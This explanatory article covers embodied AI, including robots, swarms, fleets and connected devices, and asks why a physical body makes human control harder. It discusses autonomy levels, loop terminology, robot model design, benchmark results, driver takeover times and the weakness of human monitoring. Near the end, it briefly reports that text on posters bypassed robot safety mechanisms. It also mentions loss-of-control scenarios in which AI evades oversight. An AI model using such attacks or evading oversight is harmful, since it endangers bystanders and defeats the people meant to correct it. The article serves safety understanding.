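# Robots, multi-machine systems and connected devices as autonomous AI: how a physical body changes human control

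## What are embodied, multi-node and connected autonomous systems?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a vehicle. Such machines already deliver packages, patrol public spaces as security guards and help care for people in elder-care homes. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places the field where classical robotics overlaps with AI that has no body, such as chatbots and virtual assistants. These programs have some capacity to reason about unfamiliar situations, while most classical robots, such as the arms on a production line, have little.

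Robotics and research on robot safety are both decades old. Perlo and colleagues concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term, useful for setting recent work apart from traditional robotics. The recent change is the use of general-purpose AI models. An older factory robot repeats a program written for one job. Models trained on large amounts of text and images can take an instruction in ordinary words and apply it to objects that nobody programmed the machine to handle. Some of them, called vision-language-action models, output the robot's movements directly. By 2025, robots had finished half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little prior information about the task.

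### Sensing, deciding and acting

Every such machine repeats a cycle in which sensors measure the surroundings, a program selects an action, and actuators carry it out. The action changes the surroundings, and the sensors register the change. IEEE's *Control Systems* describes this as a closed loop, in which a controller compares the current state of a process with the desired one and keeps applying corrections.

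The "think" step in the popular formula "sense, think, act" can be very simple. In an interview for Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons, the roboticist Noel Sharkey explained that "think" means only processing if-then commands. A large neural network can perform this step instead, and the rest of the cycle stays the same.

A machine usually runs several of these cycles at once, at very different speeds. TRL's *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, written for construction machinery, splits the cycle into observing, understanding, deciding and acting, and applies it to long-term strategy, to tactics and to movements that take about a second. For a digger, these might be the plan for the site, the choice of the next trench and the path of the bucket through the soil. A site manager has time to approve the first two but not the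 third, and this difference in speed causes much of the difficulty with human control.

A text-only program has no actuator. For robots, ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines an actuator as a mechanism that converts electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or other energy into motion. In connected devices the word also covers valves, locks and switches. If a language model prints the sentence "open the valve", the valve stays shut unless somebody reads the sentence, believes it and walks over to open it. If the model's output is wired to a motor on the valve, water flows whether or not anyone saw the message. This removes the reader, who had been a kind of unplanned safeguard. Software can also do damage without a motor, by deleting files or moving money, but it needs an actuator or a person to move anything in the physical world. Direct physical harm comes first in Perlo and colleagues'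 list of risks.

### Robots, swarms, fleets and connected devices

The simplest case is a single robot, such as a Roomba vacuuming a room. ISO defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. This definition requires some autonomy, so an arm that a person steers from a distance is only a "robotic device". Human Rights Watch, however, counts remote-controlled drones as robots. The word "robot" in a law or a news report may therefore or may not include machines that a person steers.

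A multi-node system is a group of machines that share a task by exchanging messages. A swarm is a multi-node system of many machines that coordinate through local rules, with no central controller. Each machine responds to its neighbours and immediate surroundings, and the group's behaviour results from these responses. In 2014, Harvard researchers demonstrated a swarm of 1,024 small robots called Kilobots. A fleet is many machines that run the same software under one operator, such as a company's driverless taxis. The taxis may never exchange messages, but any fault in their software is present in all of them.

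Connected devices are the least obvious case because they don't look like robots. The Internet of Things consists of everyday and industrial devices that have sensors or actuators and a network connection. The definition used by NIST, the US government's standards institute, requires at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface. Fagan (2025), in a NIST presentation, notes that the US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 uses the same definition. A device can therefore qualify with only a sensor, like a leak detector under a washing machine, or only an actuator, like a motorised valve on the water main. If software in a cloud service closes the valve when the detector gets wet, the combined system can sense, decide and act, which neither device could do alone. According to NIST, a typical customer's system combines several products, so the detector, the software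 and the valve may well come from three companies, none of which designed the whole system.

### Autonomy in a task and a setting

Engineers who study human-machine teams mostly think a machine's autonomy depends on its task and setting, though people often speak of it as a fixed feature of the machine. ISO defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and adds in a note that the degree of autonomy is something to evaluate for a particular application. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) observes that a home thermostat does its one small job without help or minute-to-minute orders. The same thermostat would be useless outdoors in Antarctica.

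Whether a machine counts as autonomous depends on its task. Designers built the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a driverless-car competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, to navigate a given course without a driver, and on that course the cars counted as fully autonomous. Yet Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the same cars might have been far from autonomous at a related task, such as going to the shop for groceries. The cars handled only the navigation to a goal that people had chosen. Some entries that failed the full course could follow a road but could not cope with traffic, and they too would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough.

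Bradshaw and colleagues also divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. The early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. Because a failure would have cost so much, NASA did not fully trust their capabilities and had a large team of engineers direct them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, gets people hurt by letting a machine run freely in situations beyond its abilities.

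The best-known attempt to put degrees of autonomy on a scale came from the seabed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. They saw no prospect at the time of building a completely autonomous undersea robot. Their practical alternative was supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and then monitors it, together with a scale of ten ways to divide a decision between person and computer. The original table ran to three pages. Later authors mostly reproduce a condensed version:

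| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person takes every decision and action. |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the alternatives to a few. |
| 4 | The computer suggests one. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts. |
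| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person. |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request. |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person. |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person. |

A coarser vocabulary is now more common, especially in debates about weapons. A human is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, where nothing happens until a person acts or approves. At level 6 a human is on the loop, because the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. From level 7 upwards the person learns of the action afterwards or never, and is out of the loop for that action. Human Rights Watch defined the three terms for robots that select targets and use force. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines them more generally as direct involvement in a process, oversight of a process that otherwise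 runs automatically, and absence from the process. A car like those in the Urban Challenge fits two of these descriptions at once. A person is in the loop for the destination, because the car goes nowhere until somebody sets one, but out of the loop for the steering, or on it if somebody follows the car with a remote stop button.

In both vocabularies, a single level is a poor description of a whole mission. The original title of the ten-level table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and even a drive across town contains thousands of steps. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. At level 3 the computer only narrows the options, but if the person has no other way to find out what the options were, the computer may in effect have made the decision. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that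 the department stop debating definitions of levels. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, that a mission consists of many functions, some of them running at the same time, and that each can have its own division of work between person and computer at a given moment. The International Maritime Organization has four degrees of autonomy for ships, and the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes that a ship may likewise operate at more than one of them within a single voyage.

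The loop terms are also a problem because a person can be on the loop in name only. Human Rights Watch therefore classes a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent. Its report notes that even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots, thought oversight would be ineffective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp. DiNapoli argues that the US Department of Defense should replace the loop terms with the goal of "meaningful human control".

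### Two meanings of control

Many robot designers would find the phrase "human control" puzzling, because in control engineering "control" means keeping a quantity near a target by measuring it and correcting for the error. For example, when a hill slows a car that is using cruise control, a sensor detects the drop in speed and the controller opens the throttle until the car returns to the speed the driver set. *Overview of the Field*, a survey chapter on control engineering, defines control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems, and its examples range from fly-by-wire aircraft to the protocols that route internet traffic. This kind of control doesn't need a person once someone has set the target.

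In AI safety, control means that people can understand what a system is doing, correct it and stop it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of that report, describes the opposite, loss of control, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, which might happen if they became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for assessing this risk.

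A machine can regulate its own motion well even when people cannot direct or stop it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a drone might hold its altitude to within a few centimetres while flying to an address that nobody can now change. An engineer would call its control excellent, but the people at that address have no control over it. A prototype robot arm might wobble, yet a technician with a hand on the power switch can stop it. The two kinds of control are still connected, because a command to stop does little good unless the feedback loop in the brakes carries it out properly.

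Human control, in the AI-safety sense, requires that someone knows what the machine is doing, someone can change or stop it in time, and someone is accountable for what it does.

Each condition can fail on its own. People lack the knowledge they need when they work with what the engineer David Woods calls "strong silent automation", machines that do their job well but give the people around them no signals from which to predict what comes next. Even people with perfect information can intervene too late. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft without people in the loop because commands from Earth would have arrived too late to deal with urgent problems. Designers can also overlook the need for timely intervention. Johnson and colleagues noticed that one level in the 1978 scheme has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying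 list of human and computer functions does not include a stop function.

Answerability differs from the other conditions because engineers cannot build it into the machine. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people can bear responsibility for consequences, and that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. But answerability is the easiest condition to meet on paper, because an organisation can always name someone as responsible for a machine. In 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described how automation was creating a growing number of jobs in which operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

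## How is a robot given autonomy?

To make a classical industrial robot put a cup in a sink, a programmer has to write out the whole movement beforehand, including where the gripper closes and the path to the sink. The arm repeats that path exactly, so if someone has moved the cup ten centimetres, the gripper misses it. Robots that walk as well as grasp have traditionally used a separate program for each, joined by fixed rules (walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again). In *Introducing Helix 02*, a description of the software in its humanoid robots, the company Figure calls these handoffs between programs slow and brittle.

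Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, a Google DeepMind announcement, that most robots are still either pre-programmed or teleoperated (driven by a person from a distance). A fixed program has a great advantage for human control because an engineer can read it and know where the robot's arm will be at any moment. Nobody writes out the path a newer robot's arm will take, so engineers have no path to read.

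### From a sentence to a motor

The newer robots usually split the job between a planner, a movement policy and motor controllers.

The planner is a model trained on text and images. It receives the instruction and the camera images and breaks the job into steps such as "pick up the cup" and "walk to the sink". Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes in text, images, video and sound but outputs only text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). Another program has to turn that text into motion.

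The movement policy turns an instruction such as "pick up the cup" into a stream of target positions for the joints of the arm and hand. Roboticists use "policy" to mean anything that maps sensor readings to actions. The motor controllers then push each joint towards its target and correct errors, using the same kind of feedback as cruise control. On a humanoid, this lowest layer also has to keep the robot upright, since lifting something changes the robot's balance.

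Figure says Helix 02's movement policy produces 200 sets of joint targets a second, and the controller beneath it runs 1,000 times a second. Figure describes the planner only as slow. In the 2025 version, the planner ran seven to nine times a second, according to *Figure Helix*, a summary of that system.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a model from the startup Physical Intelligence that runs more slowly. Most of its robots receive 50 commands a second, and one pair of heavy industrial arms receives 20. The planner issues a new step only when the job reaches its next stage. A separate image generator produces a picture of how the scene should look when the step is finished, for instance with the gripper closed around a cup. The system requests a new picture whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed.

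| Layer | Its output for the cup | Helix 02 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | "Pick up the cup" | Slow (7–9 Hz in the 2025 version) | A new step when the job moves on; a new goal picture after 4 seconds at most |
| Movement policy | Target positions for the joints | 200 Hz | 20 or 50 Hz, computed in batches |
| Motor control | Commands to the motors | 1,000 Hz | A simple feedback controller on each robot |

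### Pictures in, movements out

The movement policy in both systems is a vision-language-action model. π0.7 has about five billion parameters. Four billion of them belong to a vision-language model that was trained on images and text before it received any robot data, which is probably where much of its information about cups and sinks comes from. The model receives views from up to four cameras, some frames from the past few seconds, the current joint positions and the prompt. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the "action expert", uses the larger network's internal activity to produce the movements.

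During training, the developers show the model recordings of robots at work and adjust its parameters, θ, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here *o* stands for the recent camera images and joint positions, *C* for the prompt, and *a* for the next *H* commands in the recording. Training makes the recorded commands as probable as possible, given the images, joint positions and prompt. The formula has no term for safety or for outcomes such as spilled coffee, so these affect the result only through the recordings and the labels that people attach to them.

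π0.7 optimises an approximation of this quantity with a method called flow matching. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a usable movement. This may seem a roundabout way to pick up a cup, but there is usually more than one good way to do it. If some demonstrators took the cup by the handle and others by the rim, a network that simply learned the average would send the gripper somewhere in between.

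The network outputs a "chunk" of 50 commands, which covers one second at 50 Hz. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new chunk computed from newer images. The main reason for using chunks is speed, because the arm would keep stalling if the network produced one command at a time. Ai and colleagues prepared the model for computing delays of up to 240 milliseconds, during which the motors need 12 commands. With chunks, the arm can finish the old movement while the network computes the next one. The training included simulated delays so that the two movements would join smoothly.

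The drawback is that the arm always moves on slightly old information. With 25 commands per chunk and the longest delay, a movement may be based on pictures about three-quarters of a second old. If somebody takes the cup away in the meantime, the gripper still goes to where the cup was.

### Learning from people and from simulation

Much of the training data comes from teleoperation. A person moves a small copy of the robot's arm, or wears a virtual-reality headset, and the real robot follows while a computer records the images and commands. For *RoboColosseum*, a large test of robot models on physical machines, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such demonstrations for each of 20 tasks.

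Physical Intelligence also used first-person videos of people, material from the web and recordings of its earlier models, including their failures. The company labeled each attempt with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding by training models on increasingly large and messy sets of recordings. Models trained with labels kept improving as the sets grew, but more data could make the results worse if the labels were left out.

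Simulation is useful for teaching skills such as balance, because a simulated robot can fall over repeatedly without breaking anything. Figure trained its 1,000 Hz controller entirely in simulation. The controller learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of human movement in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The environments varied at random, a technique called domain randomisation, which is meant to produce a wide enough range of simulated floors and bodies to include the real ones. Figure says the controller then worked directly on real robots.

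A model often performs worse in the world than it did in simulation. This drop is called the reality gap, and Perlo and colleagues count it among the sources of accidental harm. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that simulations fail to capture fully, including contact physics, actuator errors and sensor noise. For example, a real cup may be wet, which changes its friction from the value set in the simulation.

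RoboDojo tested ten models both in simulation and on physical arms. InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation but second on the physical arms, so a buyer who relied on the simulated ranking would have passed it over. The difference in rank isn't a clean measure of the gap between simulated and real performance, because the tasks differed and the models were trained separately for each setting.

### How often the robots succeed

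Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rates are often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. In one test, the model folded shirts with the heavy industrial arms, although it had no recordings of those arms handling laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who were also new to folding shirts with those arms.

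Google's figures for Gemini Robotics 2 vary more. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports from the company's charts that a humanoid succeeded in 76.3% of attempts to pick things up from a shelf and 45.7% of attempts from the floor. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Two-fingered grippers on a pair of fixed arms scored between 74.2% and 89.6%.

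All of these results come from developers, on tasks they chose themselves. The two large outside evaluations of 2026 produced much lower figures. Nguyen and colleagues sent robots to 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, where local evaluators made up tasks using whatever was at hand. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories. The success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that people rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. Two general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 11 and 12 percentage points more task progress than the specialised robot models they were paired against.

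After training on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site with the same robot, the best model for each of three types of arm succeeded in 82% to 94% of trials. On a humanoid, the Unitree G1, no model completed any of the five tasks.

These results are hard to combine into one number, even for a single model. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 appears in several of the evaluations, each time after further training for the test:

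| Test of π0.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, 50 simulated tasks | 80% |
| RoboDojo, 42 simulated tasks | 7% |
| RoboDojo, 18 tasks on physical arms | 13% |
| RoboColosseum, 5 tasks on a single research arm | 84% |
| RoboColosseum, 5 tasks on a two-armed robot | 94% |

The RoboTwin figure comes from *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026). Success rates, like autonomy, are specific to a task and a setting. RoboDojo puts up to 25 distracting objects on the table, compared with at most ten in RoboTwin, and adds tasks that require memory or precision. Modest changes can also lower success rates. In *X2Real* (2026), another simulated test, one model fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions no longer resembled its training.

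The low scores were due to the control software, since the hardware could do everything the tasks required. When expert teleoperators drove RoboDojo's physical arms through the same 18 tasks, they succeeded every time, while the best model succeeded 12.8% of the time.

### Where a person can step in

The planner is the easiest part for people to access, if its steps are in ordinary words. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, users can redirect Google's robots in everyday language while the robots are moving. Parada adds that the company now tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain.

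A person can do the planner's job. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's summary of its research, describes a robot that was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the team could train a planner on that person's instructions so that the robot could do the task without human help.

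In Helix 02, the planner passes lists of numbers to the movement policy instead of sentences, so a supervisor has nothing to read or approve at that point.

Nobody can individually approve a movement policy's commands at 50 or even 200 a second, but a person can take over by teleoperation or end the attempt. Evaluators in RoboColosseum stopped runs that threatened to damage the robot or the objects around it. For safety, they abandoned one model's drawer task after a single trial and another's microwave task after nine. People have to set nearly all their controls on the motor controllers in advance, for example by limiting speed and force. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends placing such machine-specific controllers beneath the vision-language-action model to avoid collisions and moderate force. Some robots also have runtime safety filters, which are separate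 programs that check each movement before it happens.

A person can approve every step of the plan and still not have the robot under control, because the words leave out most of what the limbs will do. "Put the cup in the sink" could describe lowering the cup gently or dropping it from half a metre. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle, which is why they added the goal pictures. A supervisor could in principle inspect those pictures too, but they show where a movement should end and little about how the arm gets there.

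A supervisor would have approved the same plan for two models that performed very differently in RoboColosseum, where several models learned to close a laptop from the same 100 demonstrations. One model touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 trials, but failed to get it halfway down in 24 of them. Another nearly closed the lid in 24 trials and fully closed it in seven.

π0.7 also produced movements that nobody had demonstrated. The teleoperators who recorded how to put a shirt in a bag had held the bag open with one robot arm and inserted the shirt with the other. On a taller robot with a single arm, the model simply picked up the shirt and placed it in the bag. In this case the surprise was welcome, but the instruction gave no hint of it.

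Small changes of wording can also have large effects. One of the model's developers recalls in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that the rate rose to 95% after about half an hour spent refining the explanation of the task.

In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that checks on text do not verify whether a movement respects the limits of the machine and its surroundings. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action, so they want developers to check the proposed movements as well as the text.

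### When the robot is really a person

On video, a teleoperated robot can look just like an autonomous one. The equipment is often the same, because an operator can use the rig that records training demonstrations to control the robot during a show. The teleoperated robot will usually look more capable, as the gap in RoboDojo between 100% for teleoperation and 12.8% for autonomous control suggests.

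Some robots that appeared autonomous in public demonstrations were teleoperated, but there seems to be no reliable figure for how often this happens. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt, and added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. Some developers now label their videos. Figure describes its own as "fully autonomous, not teleoperated", including one in which a robot spends four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher. If one trusts the company, the label establishes that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, but a video of one successful run does not show how often the robot succeeds.

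In commercial use, companies are more open about combining human and machine control. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a real cleaning business ran autonomously 92% of the time. Over a ten-hour day, the remaining 8% comes to 48 minutes. Physical Intelligence also quotes a partner company that credits the newer model with "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". Such a team might control the arms directly, which is called teleoperation, or it might provide remote assistance by answering the robot's questions or approving a plan while the robot controls its own movements. A customer watching the laundry being folded would struggle to tell which was happening.

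## Why is a machine that acts in the physical world harder to control?

If a body makes a machine harder for people to control, there must be a reason beyond the speed of its movements. A robot can make 50 movements a second, too many for a person to approve one by one, but people don't approve each operation of an ordinary computer program either.

Perlo and colleagues argue that embodied AI carries risks of its own, which they sort into four groups. The physical risks are deliberate and accidental injury. The informational risks include robots that record people in their homes or give them false answers. The economic risks are lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power among those who own the robots. The social risks include bias, unclear liability, decisions nobody can explain and unhealthy attachment to machines. Perlo and colleagues accept that much of this also applies to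 AI without a body, but they don't think making language models safe would be enough. A body puts the machines in homes, workplaces and streets, and it makes many of the risks more immediate, since a malfunction during surgery, for example, can kill the patient.

The argument that physical machines are harder to control depends on five specific claims: some harm is permanent, events continue while people think, sensors miss things, bystanders never agreed to take part, and nobody can test every rare situation. Much of the list has little to do with control. For example, a robot can put warehouse workers out of a job while obeying every instruction.

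Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, contrasts robots with ordinary software. American courts limited software companies' liability early on, partly by refusing compensation for purely financial losses, and the public got used to programs that crash. Hardly anyone would think of suing Microsoft because Word lost a manuscript. Robots run on the same sort of code, which may have many authors and interact with other code in ways that nobody foresaw, but their errors can injure people. Calo describes this as combining "the generative promiscuity of data with the capacity to do physical harm".

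Calo argues that robots differ from older things that can cause harm at a distance, such as bullets, because robots are programmable. Two physically identical robots can behave very differently because of a small difference in their software, so a person can't tell what a robot will do by looking at it. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) replied that a technology has no essential characteristics apart from how people use it. This seems right, at least for control, because the same robot arm with the same software is a much smaller problem behind a factory fence than in a nursery.

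### Harm that cannot be undone

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot safety research lab called Convergent Robotics, consider direct contact with the world the most dangerous property of such machines because it often makes the consequences irreversible. Some of their examples involve harm without a collision, where a robot might hand a knife to a toddler or an automated laboratory might make and release a toxic compound. They argue that existing safety standards, which deal with harm on impact, do not cover such cases.

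Software can do permanent damage too, for example by leaking a medical record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter the work of software agents, has a separate category for consequences outside the system that remain after somebody restores it. But many physical mistakes are easy to reverse, such as putting a cup in the wrong cupboard.

Engineers can often make software's actions reversible by keeping backups, trying a change on a copy first or holding a payment for a day. These methods cannot undo an injury, such as the loss of a hand. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to think physical machines are harder to control when they can injure people, but a rather weak one otherwise. Where injury is possible, correcting the machine afterwards is worth much less, so people have to be able to control it before or during the movement.

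### How far a machine travels before anyone reacts

If a chatbot asks a question and the user goes to lunch, nothing happens until the user comes back. A robot carrying a tray down a corridor keeps covering ground while its supervisor thinks. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes engage and *a* is the braking deceleration. During the delay, the machine travels at full speed. Braking then takes *v/a* seconds at an average of half that speed, which gives the second term.

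The table compares a robot that moves at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 m/s and brakes gently at 2 m/s² with a car that moves at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) and brakes hard at 7 m/s².

| Delay | Robot stops after | Car stops after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.3 m | 20 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.8 m | 33 m |
| 3 s | 5.1 m | 53 m |
| 5 s | 8.1 m | 80 m |
| 13 s | 20 m | 187 m |

With a 3-second delay, the robot covers 4.5 of its 5.1 metres before it begins to brake, so better brakes would hardly help. Many kitchens are less than five metres long. A robot arm leaves even less time. A gripper moving at 1 m/s reaches someone's fingers 30 centimetres away in 0.3 seconds.

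The best measurements of how long people take to intervene come from car research. Researchers define takeover time as the interval between a warning or critical event and the driver's intervention, usually by steering or braking. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, give the overall mean of these times as 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. With a takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the car in the table needs 49 metres.

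The longest times don't show that people can't act faster. In the slowest experiment, drivers used about 20 seconds of a 60-second countdown, while in one of the fastest they only had to brake at a bright red stop sign. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment and when the warning was a sound or a vibration. Holding a device or looking away from the road slowed them down.

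A minority of drivers also take much longer than average, and Liang and colleagues warn that a car designed around the mean leaves them too little time. In their review, times were shorter in real cars than in simulators, and the means for real cars ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. According to an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds. A car at 30 mph covers 94 metres in that time, so it would have to recognise the problem that far ahead. However, drivers may take very early warnings for false alarms.

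People who supervise vehicles remotely take longer still to respond. In a Coventry University study, *Overloaded, underloaded, or in control* (2025), they took 13 seconds on average, according to the IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*. Normally nobody relies on these supervisors for emergency braking, which would make the 187 metres in the table alarming. According to *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), which drew on expert interviews, the remote operator would receive a vehicle that has already put itself in a low-risk state, probably a standstill.

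A program can delete a database faster than a robot can swing its arm, so speed alone doesn't distinguish robots from software. But developers can make a program pause between steps, and nothing keeps moving while it waits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed software agents, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some robots, such as a slow vacuum cleaner, can pause almost as easily. A car on a motorway can't, and neither can a robot that is halfway through lifting a patient. For machines like these, the strongest argument that they are harder to control is that people have too little time to intervene.

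### Why watching is weak control

Takeover experiments usually include a warning or an obvious hazard. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates warnings with 64.7% shorter takeover times. But a machine that has misread its surroundings may give no warning, and then a person has to notice the problem unaided.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are bad at monitoring automated systems. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, then ask those same people to catch the automation's mistakes. Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. Having them write a log doesn't solve this, because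 people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an attentive supervisor faces what Bainbridge called an "impossible task". If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one wheel of a delivery robot begins to drag, for example, the controller sends more power to that wheel and the robot keeps driving straight. The supervisor sees nothing wrong until the motor reaches its limit and the robot swerves.

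Loss of skill makes an operator worse at taking over from the machine. Bainbridge described studies in which experienced plant operators made a few smooth adjustments while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot the target. Because manual skills fade without practice, an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner when taking over, probably in an emergency that calls for unusual skill. The comparison to a beginner is an inference, since the studies compared two groups of operators and did not follow anyone losing a skill. Bainbridge also noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas the driver of an automated car may get a few seconds.

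Later experiments measured the decline in attention directly. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants watched for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. By the end they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly. They also found the work stressful, although they had almost nothing to do.

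In a follow-up, 60 licensed drivers had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at junctions from vehicles that stuck out into their lane, which they were told the automation could not detect. Their accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Accuracy was at best about 88% in the first ten minutes, so even fresh drivers missed roughly one hazard in eight. That would be respectable for a second layer of protection, but poor if the driver is the only protection.

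Real supervision is probably duller than the experiments that study it. McWilliams and Ward's *Underload on the Road* (2021) reviewed about 20 studies of attention in partly automated cars, only two of which took place on real roads. It reports that performance on monitoring tasks drops mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. It also cites an analysis of one car on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. As automation improves, these gaps grow longer and the driver gets less practice at taking over.

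People also pay too little attention when they supervise software, but the physical world makes this more dangerous by removing the time to recover. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with software agents described checking less when they were short of time or trusted the AI, sometimes without noticing that they had stopped checking properly. Someone who skims an agent's report can often reread it before anyone acts on it, but a driver who misses a stopped lorry has no time to look again.

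Bainbridge concluded that if a failure develops within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. More than three decades later, in a similarly titled retrospective, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch (2017) judged that the problems Bainbridge had raised were still unresolved.

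### What the sensors miss

A robot has to infer its surroundings from camera images and other measurements, and something is always out of view or out of focus, whereas a program that opens a file normally reads exactly what the file contains. For example, a car's software might classify a dog-shaped novelty trailer as an animal, and would then have to reconcile that with the trailer's motorway speed.

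Such errors usually spread. Feng and colleagues trace how faults and attacks pass from one layer of a robot to the next until they have physical effects. If a vision system mistakes a glass of bleach for water, the planner can produce a sensible plan for serving it, and the arm can carry out that plan without a faulty movement. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Alt and colleagues describe real-world trials in which text on posters and bags bypassed robots' safety mechanisms at various distances, angles and light levels.

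Software agents also receive false information, including web pages with hidden instructions, but the larger difference is that a robot's actions are harder to check. A safety program on a robot can enforce "stay a metre away from people" only if something has correctly detected the people, and it often has to use the same cameras as the program it checks. A remote human supervisor, who sees only what the cameras send, may have the same problem.

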